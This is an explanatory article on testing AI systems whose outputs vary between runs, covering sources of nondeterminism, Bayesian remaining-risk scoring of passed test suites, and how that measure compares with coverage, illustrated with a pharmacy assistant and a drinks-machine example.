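# Designing test suites for AI systems whose outputs vary: remaining risk, coverage and suite size

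## What testing means when outputs vary between runs

A test suite for an AI system is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for deciding whether the system handled each one acceptably. Developers run suites before releasing a system and again after changing it, and auditors and customers use the results to judge whether the system is good enough for a given purpose. The practice comes from ordinary software, where the same input normally produces the same output, so one run of a test is enough for that input. One run is not enough for a large language model, which can return different outputs for the same input because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The same is true of agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a browser or a database.

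Suppose a pharmacy deploys an assistant built on a language model, and a tester asks it the same question about a child's dose of a painkiller 100 times. Ninety-eight answers are correct, and two give the adult dose. The tester can mark each run as a pass or a fail, but can describe the prompt only by its probability of failing, which is about 2% on this evidence. If 2% is the true figure, a tester who asks the question once will see a correct answer 98% of the time, and one who asks five times will see five correct answers about 90% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 parents ask the question in a year, the pharmacy can expect about 200 of them to receive the adult dose.

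Software engineers know a milder form of this problem as the flaky test, which passes in one run and fails in the next although nobody has changed the program. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, extend the comparison to agents, where flakiness can be normal. The benchmark paper *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of 32 test points with one coding agent. Fifteen points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so a total can be stable even when individual results are very unstable. The benchmark's developers chose a mid-range model because it would show variation, and stronger models may show much less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the same score across five runs on almost all of the 50 computer-use tasks. Even with results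 that consistent, five repeats would usually miss a failure as rare as the pharmacy's.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate random sampling. At each step the model assigns a score y_i to every candidate token i, and the serving software picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(y_i/T), where T is the sampling temperature. Lowering T concentrates the choice on the highest-scoring tokens, and by convention T = 0 means always taking the single highest-scoring one. In theory, the same input should then give the same output every time.

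Setting the temperature to 0 often does not make a model's outputs repeatable in practice. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models of that period on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15% between runs. The cause was uncertain until September 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced it to how servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a different order gives a slightly different sum. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends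 on that choice. The laboratory requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next one, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the laboratory used routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

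Anyone who serves an open-weight model can get this repeatability, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Its method also works above temperature 0 if the user fixes the random seed.

Customers of commercial models mostly cannot make outputs deterministic. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, repeating each identical request five times on each of two days with the most deterministic settings that each deployment accepted. Every request asked for a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine) on a point of medical-device guidance. In 12 of the 14 deployments, at least one label changed. Within a single day, the label changed on 11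 of the 70 prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface and on 6 for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignore it, according to the provider's documentation. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also reject a temperature of 0. Suzuki works for a company that has built a deterministic alternative, and the preprint covers one narrow kind of task, but its result points in the same direction as the earlier measurements.

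An agent's output also varies because its environment does. Tools can respond late or return different data, and an early difference then sends the agent down another path. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The share of tasks solved in a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, and temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Variation also differs between models. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the distinct action sequences in five runs at temperature 0 and found an average of 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

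The model itself may also change without notice. In Suzuki's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the labels stayed the same within each day, but one or two (depending on the access route) differed between the days, although the model name had not changed. Suzuki measured from outside and does not claim to know why. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a much larger shift found by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

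Making the system return the same output for the same input would remove some of this variation, but that output could still be wrong. The tester would also see only the answer to one exact wording, and the next parent will phrase the question differently.

### Failures, faults and evidence

Testers of such a system need to distinguish the failures they observe from the faults that make them possible. A *run* is one sampled execution of the system on one prompt or task, and a *failure* is an unacceptable output or action observed in a run. A *fault* is a persistent defect that makes failures possible on some class of inputs. In the pharmacy example, the two adult doses are failures. The fault might be that the assistant overlooks the patient's age when the question mentions it only in passing, in which case the input class would be dosing questions about children.

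The *error probability* of an input class, p_e, is the probability, before testing, that the class contains a fault. Its *failure probability*, p_f, is the probability that a run on the class shows a failure if the class contains a fault. Variation between runs matters because it can make p_f small, and a fault with a small p_f can go undetected through many runs. A suite gives a *clean result* when none of its runs shows a failure.

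The *failure rate*, p, is the share of runs that fail under a stated mix of inputs and a stated scoring rule. For a claim about real users, the relevant mix is the *use distribution*, the mix of inputs that the system receives in deployment (software engineers call it the operational profile). A suite's failure rate can be far higher than the one users experience if the suite is full of trick questions, or far lower if its questions are easy. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) advises developers to sort prompts into categories that represent production traffic, add the bugs that users report, and distrust the dataset when scores are high but users are unhappy.

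Failures also differ in severity. A *severity weight*, w, is a number for how bad a failure is. Whoever owns the risk has to set it, because tests can't determine it. The pharmacy might give a curt reply a weight of 1 and a dangerous dose a weight of 1,000.

A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, must then decide whether each run failed. Judging is harder than comparing an output with an expected string because many differently worded answers can be equally acceptable, and a model used as the judge adds variation of its own. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) studied this variation in *red-teaming*, the practice of deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which an attack draws a harmful response. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten,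 instead of a single one, lowered the measured rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, which suggests that the judge caused it. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

An attack success rate can be higher than the failure rate per run, because some attacks try many variants of a prompt and count a success if any one of them works. A system with an attack success rate of 80% may therefore still refuse most individual attempts. To make a rate interpretable, a tester has to state the *trial*, the unit that counts as one independent observation. It may be a run, a prompt, an agent task or a whole red-teaming campaign. Running one prompt 100 times does not generally count as 100 trials.

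Most outside testers work *black-box*, meaning they can see the system's inputs and outputs but not its code, weights or internal states. They must therefore infer whether it has faults from the failures they observe, or from the absence of failures. They can express this inference statistically in two ways.

A *prior probability* is the probability that someone assigns to a claim before seeing the test results, such as a 10% chance that the child-dosing class contains a fault. It must be based on something other than the suite, such as experience with earlier versions of the system.

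A *posterior probability* is the prior probability updated with the test results. Suppose a class has a 10% prior probability of containing a fault, the fault would cause 2% of runs to fail, and a class without the fault never fails. If 100 independent runs all pass, the posterior probability of a fault is about 1.5%.

An *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. Calculating it requires no prior. At the 95% level, any failure rate above the bound would produce that few failures or fewer less than 5% of the time. Two failures in 100 independent runs give a bound of about 6.2%. Suzuki notes that five runs without a change rule out only change rates above 45%.

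### Two questions for a suite

A test suite can be scored by how much harm may remain after it passes or by how much it has checked, and people often confuse the two. *Remaining risk*, the first measure, is the expected total severity weight of the faults still present after the suite has passed. *Actual coverage*, the second, is how much passing the suite has lowered the probability of each possible fault, weighted by severity.

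Suppose that all 520 runs in the pharmacy's suite pass, 500 on opening hours and 20 on children's doses. If the dosing class is faulty and fails in 2% of runs, all 20 of its runs will still pass about two times in three, so the clean result is only weak evidence against the fault with the largest weight. The remaining risk depends heavily on how likely that fault was before testing. A developer with a strong record may have a low remaining risk after very little testing, so a low remaining risk does not show that the suite is thorough.

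Conventional software has established measures for the second question, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. These measures give little information about an agent whose behaviour depends on which tools it selects and in what order. According to Huo and colleagues, agent testing has no widely accepted standard for adequacy, and practitioners rely on project-specific judgments such as coverage of edge cases or an acceptable failure threshold.

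### Fixed suites and the search for new attacks

In a *fixed suite*, the owner chooses the prompts, the number of runs for each prompt and the scoring rule in advance, and does not change them in response to what the system does. In adaptive search, the red-teamer, whether a person or a program, reads each output and uses it to choose the next input. A fixed red-teaming suite therefore contains only attacks that somebody has already found or thought of. It may show that old attacks work on a new system, but it cannot be used to discover new ones, and a determined adversary may use attacks that are not in the suite.

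People still want fixed suites, partly because they allow comparison. An adaptive search gives each system different inputs, so a difference in failures may reflect the searcher's luck or persistence. Using the same inputs rules out that explanation, but outputs still vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points may be noise. Comparisons of prompts need the same caution. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 10 prompts 100 times each on 12 models. Variation between repeats of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of ideas and 33.7% of the variance in their number.

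Developers also use tests to check for regressions, rerunning old tests after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. When outputs vary, a test can flip between pass and fail even though nothing relevant has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two configurations that were equivalent on the first attempt. Both ran at temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks flipped. Repeating the runs and comparing failure rates would be better than treating every flip as a regression.

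Auditors need a procedure that someone else can repeat, which for a system with varying outputs means recording more than the prompts. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same version and request settings, cited different passages between repeated runs on 11 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only one through Amazon's. Because the model name alone does not identify the system tested, an audit record also needs the access route, settings and dates.

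These uses conflict somewhat with the advice of Rudd and colleagues, who say that an evaluation dataset should keep changing as the application changes, and that consistently high scores may be a sign of a weak dataset. Version control partly resolves this conflict, because the owner can freeze one edition for comparison and audit while adding newly discovered attacks to the next, as long as nobody compares scores across editions as if the prompts were the same.

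## Scoring a suite by the risk that remains after it passes

When a fixed suite passes, its owner has to decide whether to release the system, which depends on what may still be wrong with it. *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process* (Stoelinga and Timmer, 2009) gives a way to calculate this remaining risk. Stoelinga and Timmer had conventional software in mind, but they treated the system as a black box and allowed its outputs to vary between runs.

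In the slides for their conference talk, Stoelinga and Timmer introduced the idea with a rough calculation. Suppose a system has 13 places where a fault might be, each with a 10% chance of containing one, and a fault would cost $10. The tests have checked six places and found no faults. If a pass proved that a place was sound, the other seven would hold all the remaining risk, which would be 7 × 0.1 × $10 = $7. The full model is more complicated because, when outputs vary, a place can pass and still contain a fault.

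### The weighted fault specification

Stoelinga and Timmer's model starts from a diagram of correct behaviour, in which arrows for inputs and outputs lead from one state of the system to the next. A *history* (the paper's "trace") is a sequence of inputs and outputs from the starting state. For every history, the diagram shows which outputs are acceptable next. Silence counts as an output, since a system can fail by staying silent when it should respond or by responding when it should stay silent. A history has a fault if the system can produce an unacceptable output next.

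To keep the number of histories manageable, the tester groups inputs into classes and lets one input represent each class. For an assistant that answers one question at a time, a history is then a class of question, such as children's doses, and the tester can keep a table with one row per class. The classes should not overlap. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing*, which proposes a similar Bayesian scheme, notes that its score can no longer be interpreted as a probability if they do.

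A *weighted fault specification* is this description of correct behaviour plus three numbers for each history: the severity weight w, the error probability p_e and the failure probability p_f, which here applies to a single observation.

Most systems have infinitely many possible histories. To keep their total weight finite, the tester can ignore histories beyond a certain length or multiply the weight by a discount factor for each additional step.

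Stoelinga and Timmer also assume that a history without a fault never fails, and that faults at different histories are independent. They call the second assumption quite strict and defend it partly by arguing that the grouping of inputs should put related ones in the same class.

### How much a pass lowers the probability of a fault

Suppose a tester makes n observations at one history and all of them pass. This can happen in two ways. The fault may exist and have stayed hidden every time, which has probability p_e × (1 − p_f)^n. Or there may be no fault, which has probability 1 − p_e, and then the passes were certain. The probability of a fault after the passes is the first of these divided by their sum:

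P(fault after n passes) = (1 − p_f)^n p_e / ((1 − p_f)^n p_e + 1 − p_e)

Stoelinga and Timmer call this the *posterior error probability*. It is easier to understand as odds, meaning the probability that the fault exists divided by the probability that it does not. The odds start at p_e / (1 − p_e), and each pass multiplies them by (1 − p_f). Each pass therefore halves the odds of a fault that would show in half of all runs, while a single pass rules out a fault that would show in every run.

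A run changes the odds only if it reaches the history and checks the output there before sending another input.

Remaining risk is the sum, over all histories, of w times the posterior error probability. The *initial risk*, before any testing, is the sum of w × p_e. After running a suite, the tester can subtract the reduction at each observed history from the initial risk instead of recalculating the whole sum.

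### The drinks machine

Stoelinga and Timmer illustrate the calculation with a machine that sells hot drinks. A 10-cent coin should produce tea. A 20-cent coin should produce either coffee or tea. Without a coin, the machine should do nothing.

In their test, the tester inserts 20 cents and observes the result. If tea comes out, the test ends with a pass. If coffee comes out, the tester observes once more to check that nothing follows it. In their example, the tester runs this test twice. The first run produces tea, and the second produces coffee and then nothing, so the suite has observed the response to 20 cents twice and the silence after coffee once.

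The weights before discounting are 25 for a wrong response to the coin and 40 for a wrong output when the machine should be silent. Each step in the history multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the first weight becomes 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 after one step and the second becomes 40 × 0.9² = 32.4 after two.

| History observed | w | p_e | p_f | Passes | Probability of a fault afterwards | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
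| 20 cents | 22.5 | 5% | 0.4 | 2 | 1.86% | 0.707 |
| 20 cents, then coffee | 32.4 | 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60% | 0.129 |

Stoelinga and Timmer assume an initial risk of 10 for the whole machine. The remaining risk is therefore 10 − (0.707 + 0.129) = 9.164.

Two clean runs have removed only about 8% of the risk, mainly because they covered so little of the machine's behavior. The two histories in the table account for 1.45 of the initial risk of 10. Even if the tester repeated this test forever, the remaining risk could not fall below 8.55, because that much of it comes from histories the test never covers, such as the response to a 10-cent coin.

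### Faults that rarely show

The faults in the drinks machine are easy to detect. An error in handling the 20-cent coin would show in four runs out of ten. Many faults in a language model are much harder to catch, so a pass is weak evidence that they are absent. Halving the odds of a fault takes ln 2 / −ln(1 − p_f) passes, which is roughly 0.69 / p_f when p_f is small. For p_f = 0.001, that is 693 passes.

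In the master's thesis that preceded the paper, *Evaluating and Predicting Actual Test Coverage*, Timmer (2008) asks how many passes would reduce the probability of a fault from 5% to 1%. With p_f = 0.2, the answer is eight. The table applies the same formula to other failure probabilities.

| p_f | Passes to halve the odds | Passes to go from 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
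| 0.02 | 35 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,650 |

If the 20-cent fault in the drinks machine had a failure probability of 0.001, the two passes would have removed about 0.002 of risk instead of 0.707.

### Predicting the risk before running the suite

After a run, the tester knows which histories the system reached, but beforehand they can only estimate this because the system's outputs determine part of the path. In the drinks machine, a tester can check for silence after a coffee only if the machine dispenses coffee.

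To predict the remaining risk, Stoelinga and Timmer add a fourth number, the probability of each acceptable output. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the chance of reaching it in one run. Stoelinga and Timmer give wrong outputs a probability of zero because they want the risk after a pass, and if the suite fails, the developers will fix the system and test again.

Suppose the machine answers a 20-cent coin with coffee 60% of the time. In two runs, the tester will see no coffee with probability 16%, one coffee with probability 48% and two with probability 36%. The corresponding risk reductions are 0, 0.129 and 0.207, so the expected reduction is 0.136. The tester is certain to observe the response to the coin itself twice, which removes 0.707 as before. The predicted remaining risk is 10 − 0.707 − 0.136 = 9.157, very close to the 9.164 calculated after the runs.

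The same reasoning applies to an agent that sometimes takes an unusual path. Suppose a tester wants to know what the agent does after a tool returns an error, which happens in 5% of runs. A suite of 100 runs will provide about five observations of that behaviour, so the tester should count five passes rather than 100. The tester could collect the evidence in fewer runs by forcing the tool to return an error.

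### Choosing tests by expected risk reduction

Once the tester can predict the risk, they can compare possible tests before running any. The *expected risk reduction* of a test is how much adding it to the suite would lower the expected remaining risk. Stoelinga and Timmer choose tests one at a time. They add the test with the largest expected reduction, recalculate the values for the histories it observes, and then look for the next one.

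To find the best single test of a given length, they work backwards. For every possible history, they first calculate the best last step, which is always to observe, because an input with no observation after it provides no evidence. They then choose the best step before that, and so on back to the start.

When tests of the drinks machine have three steps, the best first test inserts 10 cents, observes the tea and then observes the silence after it. Its expected reduction is 0.889 in the paper, although the two parts, 0.759 and 0.129, add up to 0.888. The best test that starts with a 20-cent coin has an expected reduction of only 0.565, because the response to that coin is less likely to be faulty and a fault there would show less often.

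The second test is expected to reduce risk by 0.842. It checks that the machine is silent at the start, which accounts for 0.159 of the reduction, and then inserts 10 cents and observes the response, which accounts for the other 0.683. By the same formulas, repeating the first test would reduce risk by only about 0.48. Together the two chosen tests would remove about 1.73 of risk, roughly twice as much as the earlier pair.

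The second test scores so well partly because of the independence assumption. It inserts the same coin as the first test, but after a pause, and the model treats this as a new history about which the first test gives no information. An engineer would probably expect a machine that has just handled the coin correctly to do so again after a pause, and would give the second test a lower value.

For single questions, the expected reduction in risk from the first pass on a class simplifies to w × p_e × (1 − p_e) × p_f / (1 − p_e × p_f), so testing is most valuable where a fault would be severe, is reasonably likely and would show often. Suppose both classes in the pharmacy's suite have a 10% chance (p_e) of containing a fault that makes 2% of runs fail (p_f), with a weight (w) of 1 for opening hours and 1,000 for children's doses. The first dosing run is then expected to reduce risk 1,000 times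 as much as the first run on opening hours, and the rule would select about 350 dosing runs before the first question about opening hours.

The pharmacy's actual suite had 500 runs on opening hours and 20 on doses. If all of them pass, the remaining risk is about 69, down from 100.1. If the suite had 20 runs on opening hours and 500 on doses instead, the remaining risk would be about 0.07. That figure depends on the assumption that any dosing fault would show in 2% of independent runs. A fault that shows less often would need its own estimate.

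Scoring a finished suite takes little computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of states in the specification and roughly in proportion to the number of histories observed. Selecting tests takes much longer, because the work of finding each new test grows exponentially with its length. Stoelinga and Timmer say this growth is unavoidable as long as the value of a step depends on the whole history before it. If a user can make any of ten kinds of request at each turn, there are 1,000 possible request sequences after three turns and ten billion after ten, before counting the different possible answers. Exact selection is therefore realistic for single questions and short exchanges, but not for long agent tasks.

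### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation needs a p_e and a p_f for every row, but Stoelinga and Timmer do not cover how to estimate them in their paper. In the slides they admit that the probabilities "might be hard to find". They suggest estimating p_e from the software's change history, the complexity of the code and how often the requirements changed. Timmer adds the programmers' experience to this list, and suggests running the system before the test phase to learn how often it produces each acceptable output.

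Someone testing a commercial language model from outside can't examine its code, so most of these sources are unavailable, but past incidents and earlier versions can take their place. If the pharmacy found faults in 4 of 40 comparable input classes in earlier versions of its assistant, 10% would be a reasonable starting value of p_e for a new class. The pharmacy could estimate p_f by replaying the prompts from a past incident and counting how often the failure returns. This estimate will usually be too high, because people are more likely to notice faults that show often, and so each pass will look more informative than it is.

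The numbers can also come from expert judgement. In *Bayesian Graphical Models for High Complexity Testing*, Wooff, Goldstein and Coolen (2017) describe getting estimates from professional software testers. A tester ranked the parts of a system by how likely they were to be faulty and then judged its overall reliability, and the researchers assigned probabilities that fitted both judgements. They also recommend calibrating the estimates against results from earlier tests of similar software or of software from the same supplier.

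A fault's failure probability can depend on which other faults are present, since two faults may compete to produce the output, but ignoring such interactions is reasonable when faults are unlikely. Timmer gives an example in which one fault shows in 70% of runs on its own but in only 30% when a second fault is also present. Because the second fault has only a 5% chance of existing, the average is 68%, close to the 70% obtained by ignoring it.

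To reduce the number of estimates, Stoelinga and Timmer suggest applying the model to whole modules instead of single actions. Someone testing a language model could similarly use a few dozen broad input classes. But broader classes make the main assumption less plausible, because their inputs have less in common.

### What happens when the estimates are wrong

The table shows the remaining risk from the pharmacy's dosing class for three values of p_e, with a weight of 1,000 and a failure probability of 2%.

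| p_e | Before testing | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 10 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 69 | 14.5 |

If p_e is wrong by a factor of ten, the score is wrong by about the same factor, and further passes do not correct it. With a failure probability of 2%, someone who starts at 10% needs 119 more passes than someone who starts at 1% to reach the same probability of a fault. With a failure probability of 0.1%, the difference is about 2,400 passes. For a suite of a few hundred runs, the choice of p_e may therefore affect the score more than the test results do.

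A wrong p_f causes a different problem, which grows as testing continues. Suppose the tester assumes that a dosing fault would show in 2% of runs, but the true figure is 0.2%. With p_e at 10%, the reported risk after 100 passes is 14.5, when it should be 83. After 1,000 passes, the reported risk is less than a millionth, when it should be about 15. A tester who is unsure between the two values can split the prior between them, giving each version of the fault a 5% chance. The remaining risk after 1,000 passes is then about 7, nearly all of it from the 0.2% version.

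Stoelinga and Timmer propose their framework as a basis for this kind of *sensitivity analysis*, in which the tester varies the inputs and checks how much the result changes. An owner who receives a remaining-risk score should ask for the range of scores that plausible inputs produce. If the release decision changes within that range, better evidence about p_e and p_f may help more than additional runs.

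### An expectation, not a bound

Remaining risk is an average over the possibilities, given the priors. A score of 14.5 for the dosing class means that there is about a 1.5% chance that a fault with a weight of 1,000 exists. The score is not an upper limit on the weight of the remaining faults, even at 95% confidence. A harmless fault with a weight of 15 that almost certainly exists would produce nearly the same score. An owner who cares about the difference between these two cases needs to see each class's contribution as well as the total.

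An upper confidence bound on the failure rate needs no prior, so it would be the same for an optimist and a pessimist. If 100 independent dosing runs all pass, the bound is about 3% at the 95% level. It doesn't account for the severity of failures or a good record with earlier versions.

The score also counts each fault once, however many people it would affect. For testers who care about frequency, Timmer suggests multiplying each weight by the probability that the failure occurs. In his example, two faults with the same weight of 10 receive adjusted weights of 1.98 and 0.04, because the system rarely reaches the second one. His multiplier includes the probability that the fault exists, which the 2009 formula already counts as p_e. To avoid counting it twice, testers using that formula would multiply only by how often the failure would occur *if* the fault existed.

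### Tools, case studies and dependent faults

For future work, Stoelinga and Timmer proposed a software tool and case studies to validate the framework, and a version of the model in which faults can depend on each other. They also suggested a tool that would recalculate the probabilities during testing and use them to choose the next step. Timmer had asked for case studies on how well engineers can estimate the probabilities.

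Tools exist for related methods. Before the risk measure existed, Mengerink (2008), in *SeCo*, built a tool at Twente that selects test suites using an earlier coverage measure. *Increasing test efficiency by risk-driven model-based testing* (2018) presents RIMA, a tool that represents the system as a network of states with a probability on each transition. It adjusts these probabilities using usage data, code analysis and measurements taken while the product runs, then generates tests for the most probable paths. In case studies on digital televisions and smartphones, RIMA revealed more faults in less testing time. This is evidence that risk estimates can help testers find faults, but it doesn't show that a remaining-risk score is accurate after a suite passes.

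*Test Model Coverage Analysis under Uncertainty* (2019) cites the 2009 model as an example of risk analysis for systems that can pass a test despite having faults. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) takes a similar approach, in which the tester updates the probability of a bug after each test, assigns a loss to each class of bug and prefers tests that reduce the expected loss.

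Wooff and colleagues deal with dependent faults directly by using a *Bayesian graphical model*, a network in which each node is a possible problem and the links show which problems could cause others. In one of their examples, a program processes card numbers that may be long or short and may or may not begin with zero. A failure on a long number beginning with zero could come from a general problem with long numbers, a general problem with initial zeros, or a problem specific to the combination. If such a number passes, the tester also becomes more confident about other long numbers. In Stoelinga and Timmer's model, a pass in one class would not raise confidence in another.

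They tried the method in two industrial projects. The first was a major update to software similar to a credit-card database, for which a tester had written 233 tests. According to the network, passing the best 11 would reduce the probability of at least one remaining fault by about 95%, while 66 of the tests could add nothing. The analysis also revealed an area that the tester had not tested at all. One new test cut the residual probability of a fault by about 57%, mostly by covering this area. The second project was a one-off program for renumbering database records. Passing all 20 planned tests would have lowered the probability of a remaining fault from 0.80 to 0.21, but at least 11 of them were redundant. Using the method, they designed a suite of only six tests that, by the tester's judgements, would fully check the program.

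These figures depend on those judgements, so they show how much a suite would reassure someone who accepts the network, which could be wrong. Wooff and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of faults found during testing with the number predicted, and keeping some redundant tests as a check. If testers find many more faults than expected, the initial probabilities were probably too low. A fault that appears after release in an area counted as fully tested is more serious, since it suggests that the tester overlooked something or drew the classes too broadly.

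The method also lets the tester assign a cost, for each severity level, to releasing the software with at least one fault of that level, and choose tests that minimise the expected cost. After a repair, all earlier results still count if the repair introduced no new faults. If it may have introduced similar faults, the tester should discard results from related parts of the system. If it could have caused side effects anywhere, only the successful retest counts. Changing a language model's instructions or weights can affect unrelated behaviour, so the cautious choice is to assume the last case.

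In their second case study, they assumed that one test could fully check a class of input, which is the same as setting p_f to 1. That may be reasonable for a database program, but it removes the problem that Stoelinga and Timmer introduced p_f to solve. A suite for a language model would need both links between related faults and failure probabilities low enough that one pass is only weak evidence.

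## Scoring a suite by coverage, and where coverage and risk disagree

A coverage score measures how much a suite has checked, so it depends much less than remaining risk does on estimates of how likely each fault was before testing. The remaining-risk model grew out of a coverage measure from the same research group, which had to change the measure before it could handle systems whose outputs vary.

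### Counting the faults a suite could detect

In 2006, coverage usually meant the share of a program's statements, or of a specification's states, that the tests reached. In *A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage*, Brinksma, Stoelinga and Brandán Briones objected that such measures can give different scores to two programs that behave identically, because their code is arranged differently. They also objected that the measures ignore severity, although the same bug may matter far more in the controls of a nuclear power plant than in an electronic game.

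They defined coverage by the system's behaviour instead. The tester gives a weight to every wrong output that the system could produce, and a suite covers a fault if at least one of its tests could detect it. Stoelinga and Timmer later called this *potential coverage*:

potential coverage = total weight of the faults the suite could detect / total weight of all possible faults

Each fault counts once, however many tests could detect it. Brinksma and colleagues tried the measure on a small chat service with two users and two chat sessions. A program generated ten 30-step tests, which each covered between 4.6% and 15.3% of the total weight. These percentages add up to 102%, but the suite covered only 63% because the tests overlapped. Another suite of ten 45-step tests covered only 47%, so longer tests did not guarantee more coverage.

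The percentages also depend on how steeply the tester discounts faults that occur late in a history. All possible two-step tests together covered 91% of the weight under the steepest of the three discounts tried, but 18% under the gentlest. Brinksma and colleagues prove that a tester can always choose a discount under which tests up to any given length cover as little as desired, so a coverage percentage means little without the weights used to compute it.

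Counting each fault once makes sense for a program that always gives the same output. In the pharmacy's suite, though, the first question about a child's dose would cover the whole dosing class, and the other 19 would add nothing to the score, even though one pass is only weak evidence against a fault that rarely appears. Potential coverage also gives credit for checks that never happened. A test of the drinks machine that could check for silence after coffee gets credit for that check even if the machine dispenses tea.

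Potential coverage is at least easier to optimise than remaining risk. The value of the next step depends only on the current state, so the time needed to find the best single test grows in proportion to the test's length, rather than exponentially as it does for remaining risk.

### Counting how far each pass lowers the probability of a fault

Timmer proposed *actual coverage* in his 2008 thesis to give partial credit. A run that reveals a fault covers it completely, and a run that passes covers it partly, by making its absence more likely. Stoelinga and Timmer's 2009 paper gives a formula for suites that pass. It starts with the relative fall in a fault's probability, which can be called C:

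C = (p_e − probability of the fault after the passes) / p_e

If testing lowers a fault's probability from 10% to 4%, C is 0.6. Actual coverage is the sum of w × C over all possible faults, and dividing it by the sum of the weights gives a percentage. C is zero for faults that the suite could not have revealed.

Substituting the posterior formula used for remaining risk gives

C = (1 − p_e)(1 − q) / (1 − p_e(1 − q)), where q = (1 − p_f)^n

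Here q is the probability that an existing fault stays hidden through all n runs. If the fault was unlikely to begin with, C is close to 1 − q, the probability that n runs would reveal the fault if it existed.

In the drinks machine, two passes on the response to 20 cents lower the probability of a fault there by 63%, which adds 14.1 of that fault's weight of 22.5 to actual coverage. One pass on the silence after coffee lowers that fault's probability by 40%, which adds 12.9 of its weight of 32.4. Actual coverage is therefore 27.0, while potential coverage is the sum of the two weights, 54.9. Actual coverage would approach 54.9 if the tester kept repeating the test, and Timmer shows that the two measures always coincide after infinitely many executions.

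With the same weights and probabilities as before, the pharmacy's suite has an actual coverage of 31% if it finds no failures. Swapping the run counts, so that the dosing questions get 500 runs and opening hours get 20, raises actual coverage to 99.9% and leaves potential coverage at 100%.

### When coverage and risk call for different tests

A set of passes reduces risk by the sum of w × p_e × C, while actual coverage is the sum of w × C. The additional factor p_e makes a large difference when some faults are much more likely than others.

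Suppose a tester has one run left and must choose between two classes of input. A fault in either class would show in 10% of runs.

| Class | w | p_e | Probability of a fault after one pass | Coverage gained | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 47.4% | 0.53 | 0.263 |
| B | 12 | 1% | 0.90% | 1.19 | 0.012 |

Testing B would give more coverage, but testing A would leave less remaining risk. A fault in B would be slightly worse, but a fault in A is 50 times as likely.

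p_e still affects coverage slightly through C, but in the opposite direction. A pass multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9 in both classes, which lowers a probability of 1% by almost a tenth but a probability of 50% by only about a twentieth. Even if the two weights were equal, a tester maximising coverage would choose B, where a fault is less likely. That choice would be hard to defend if the tester trusted the estimates.

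With more runs, the rules lead to different suites. The table shows the best way to divide 40 runs under each rule, assuming every run passes.

| Aim | Runs on A | Runs on B | Actual coverage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 40 | 0 | 44% | 0.27 |
| Highest coverage | 21 | 19 | 84% | 1.00 |

Adding passes to a suite raises its coverage and lowers the expected number of faults, which fits Stoelinga and Timmer's claim that lower risk or higher coverage implies a lower expected number of faults. But the claim doesn't always hold between two different suites. Here, the suite with almost twice the coverage leaves nearly four times the risk and more faults on average.

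Minimising risk is reasonable when p_e comes from evidence such as past incidents and the owner is deciding whether to release the system, but maximising coverage is safer when p_e is a guess. Suppose the tester had swapped the two probabilities, and B actually had the 50% chance of a fault and A the 1% chance. The suite with all 40 runs on A would leave a risk of 6.0, and the more even suite 1.4.

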